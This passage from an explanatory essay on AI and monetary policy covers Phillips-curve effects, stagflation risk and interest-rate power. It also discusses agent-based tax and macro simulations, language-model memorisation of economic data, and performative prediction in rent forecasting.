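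Suppose companies are reorganising around AI and for a while produce 2 per cent less than normal with the same inputs. With *λ* at 0.25, this adds half a percentage point to inflation even though the output gap is zero. An economist who estimates a Phillips curve from the gap alone would call the extra inflation a shock. AI could also change *κ*. Better forecasting and scheduling would flatten the curve by letting firms expand cheaply, whereas dependence on scarce chips would steepen it. Such changes in technology would make old estimates of the tradeoff fail even if policy stayed the same.

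Lenzu combines this problem with a financial one. Hopes for AI can push share prices and borrowing too high while the difficulties of adopting it raise costs. Raising interest rates to contain inflation might then set off a financial crisis, and keeping them low to protect the financial system would feed inflation. This is Tinbergen's problem of two targets and one instrument, and Lenzu calls it an AI-specific risk of stagflation. Some of these conditions already exist, since companies increasingly borrow to build data centres and inflation is above target. The evidence for lost efficiency is weaker. Output per hour has grown faster since 2023, although Musalem notes that growth slowed to 0.8 per cent in early 2026.

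Lenzu also expects AI to spread information faster and make expectations more responsive, which would make policy more powerful but also spread errors faster. AI could also weaken the central bank's influence over jobs. With half of all wage contracts fixed, as in Fischer's model, a 2 per cent fall in spending lowers output by two thirds of one per cent if the central bank does nothing. If AI agents immediately renegotiated all but a tenth of contracts, output would fall by less than 0.2 per cent. The bank would then have less to stabilise, and any change in its rule would mostly affect prices.

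### Do interest rates still work?

Some critics doubt that the Federal Reserve can control inflation in such an economy, whatever it believes about AI. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Impotence of Being Kevin Warsh* refers to the "fading power of interest rates". *The Fed's most powerful economic lever is losing its edge* (Hoffman 2026) also argues that the American economy responds less to rates than it used to. The economist James Galbraith goes further in *Kevin Warsh's Best Move Is To Do Nothing* (2026), arguing that reducing inflation takes large strategic changes outside the central bank's power.

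Interest rates have barely exceeded inflation in 2026, so if inflation persists, that will not show that high real rates would fail to reduce it. Warsh said in August that he would struggle to call financial conditions restrictive. The AI boom may even be becoming more sensitive to rates, since companies that issue bonds to pay for data centres, unlike those that use their profits, cannot ignore the cost of borrowing.

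A central bank need not stop using an instrument because it has become weaker. In the earlier example of Brainard's formula, if the instrument's average effect halves and the uncertainty stays the same, the bank should move it by a quarter more than before and accept closing only half the gap on average, instead of 80 per cent.

### Simulated economies

If AI can reason about prices and taxes, economists could fill a model economy with AI agents and test policies on them. This would address Lucas's critique, because the agents could change their behavior when policy changed. *ADAGE*, a 2025 paper by Benjamin Evans and colleagues, sets up such models in two layers. Agents in the inner layer learn how to behave under the conditions they face. The outer layer changes those conditions, for example a tax rate, while taking into account that the agents will adapt. Economists can use the same setup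 to search for a good policy or to fit the model to real data.

An earlier project, *The AI Economist*, made the outer layer a government. In this simulation by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. An AI planner set income tax rates and shared the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner learned by trial and error. The workers tried to earn income without too much effort, while the planner tried to raise a combined measure of equality and productivity. In the version released in 2020, the planner scored 16 per cent higher on that measure than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

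Some simulated workers learned, without being programmed to, to lower their tax by alternating years of high and low income. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first $50,000 of a year's income and 20 per cent above it. Someone who earns $50,000 in each of two years pays $40,000 in total, while someone who earns $100,000 in one year and nothing in the next pays $30,000. This behaviour would not have appeared in a model with fixed habits. Simulations with learning agents are therefore useful for finding loopholes before people do.

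Adaptive simulations are less reliable for predicting how much revenue a tax will raise. The programmers chose the simulated workers' rewards, and a different penalty for effort would have produced different responses to tax. The simulations treat agents' rewards and learning methods as fixed, much as Lucas's followers treated tastes and technology. The planner could also practise on the same economy repeatedly, while a government learns from a single history.

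### Does a simulated Phillips curve mean anything?

Other researchers use language models as the simulated people, so they don't have to specify what people want. In *EconAgent*, published in 2024, Nian Li and colleagues had language models play 100 households. Each month, every household received a description of its circumstances and decided whether to work and how much to spend, while a simulated central bank set the interest rate. Unemployment and inflation followed a downward-sloping Phillips curve, and unemployment and output followed a relation like Okun's law. Simpler agents with programmed rules reproduced these patterns less well.

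This evidence is weaker than it would be if the agents had never read any economics. Language models learn from thousands of descriptions of the Phillips curve, so they may be reproducing a pattern they have read about. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues found in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that language models could recall exact past values of major economic indicators. Telling a model to ignore what it knew about later events did not prevent this, and models could often identify companies whose names the researchers had removed. Giving a simulated country an invented name therefore does not rule out the possibility that the model is relying on what it remembers.

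Reproducing the 1970s would not settle the question either, because the training text also includes Friedman's explanation of why the curve shifts. A better test would use a policy that nobody has written about and whose effects the researchers can work out independently. For example, the government could freeze prices in every month that follows one with heavy rainfall, and the agents would know this rule. Firms that understand it would raise prices during the rainy month, while agents that merely repeat textbook patterns would wait for inflation to rise. Researchers could then run the same game with paid human participants, as economists have done with interest-rate rules, and see whether people and models adjust in the same way.

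### Learning from a world that responds

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argued in his 2020 paper *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* that the Lucas critique also applies to machine learning. More data do not help if they all come from the same policy regime. An algorithm trained on millions of households whose incomes had always fluctuated in the usual way would misjudge the effect of a permanent tax as badly as the equation in Lucas's example, even though its estimate would be more precise. Fernández-Villaverde also doubted that a planner could collect the information it needed, since people have little reason to report it truthfully.

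Adaptive simulation partly solves the problem of fixed habits, because its agents can learn to respond to a tax that has never existed. But the simulation must give the agents the right goals, and those goals can be only partly checked against data from existing policies. Experience with similar policies elsewhere would help, as would small trials in a few places before a government applied the policy everywhere.

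AI systems can also change the patterns they learned from without any change in government policy. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, analyses what happens when people act on a model's predictions and its developers retrain it on the results. Suppose rents in a city rise by 2 per cent a year, and a company starts selling landlords a forecast. If landlords raise rents by the usual 2 per cent plus half the forecast, a first forecast of 2 per cent produces a rise of 3 per cent. The retrained model forecasts 3 per cent, and rents rise by 3.5 per cent. Forecasts and actual rises converge on 4 per cent. The model appears to improve because its errors shrink from one point to almost nothing, but it has doubled rent growth. If landlords add the whole forecast, rent growth rises by 2 points each round and every forecast is 2 points too low.

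Kydland and Prescott described the same cycle in 1977 for governments that re-estimate a model after each change of policy. In the rent example, accuracy does not show how much harm the forecast causes, because the forecast helps make itself come true. The company could measure the forecast's influence by selling the forecast in some cities and withholding it in similar ones, as long as landlords in the cities without it were not using a competitor's model trained on the same data.
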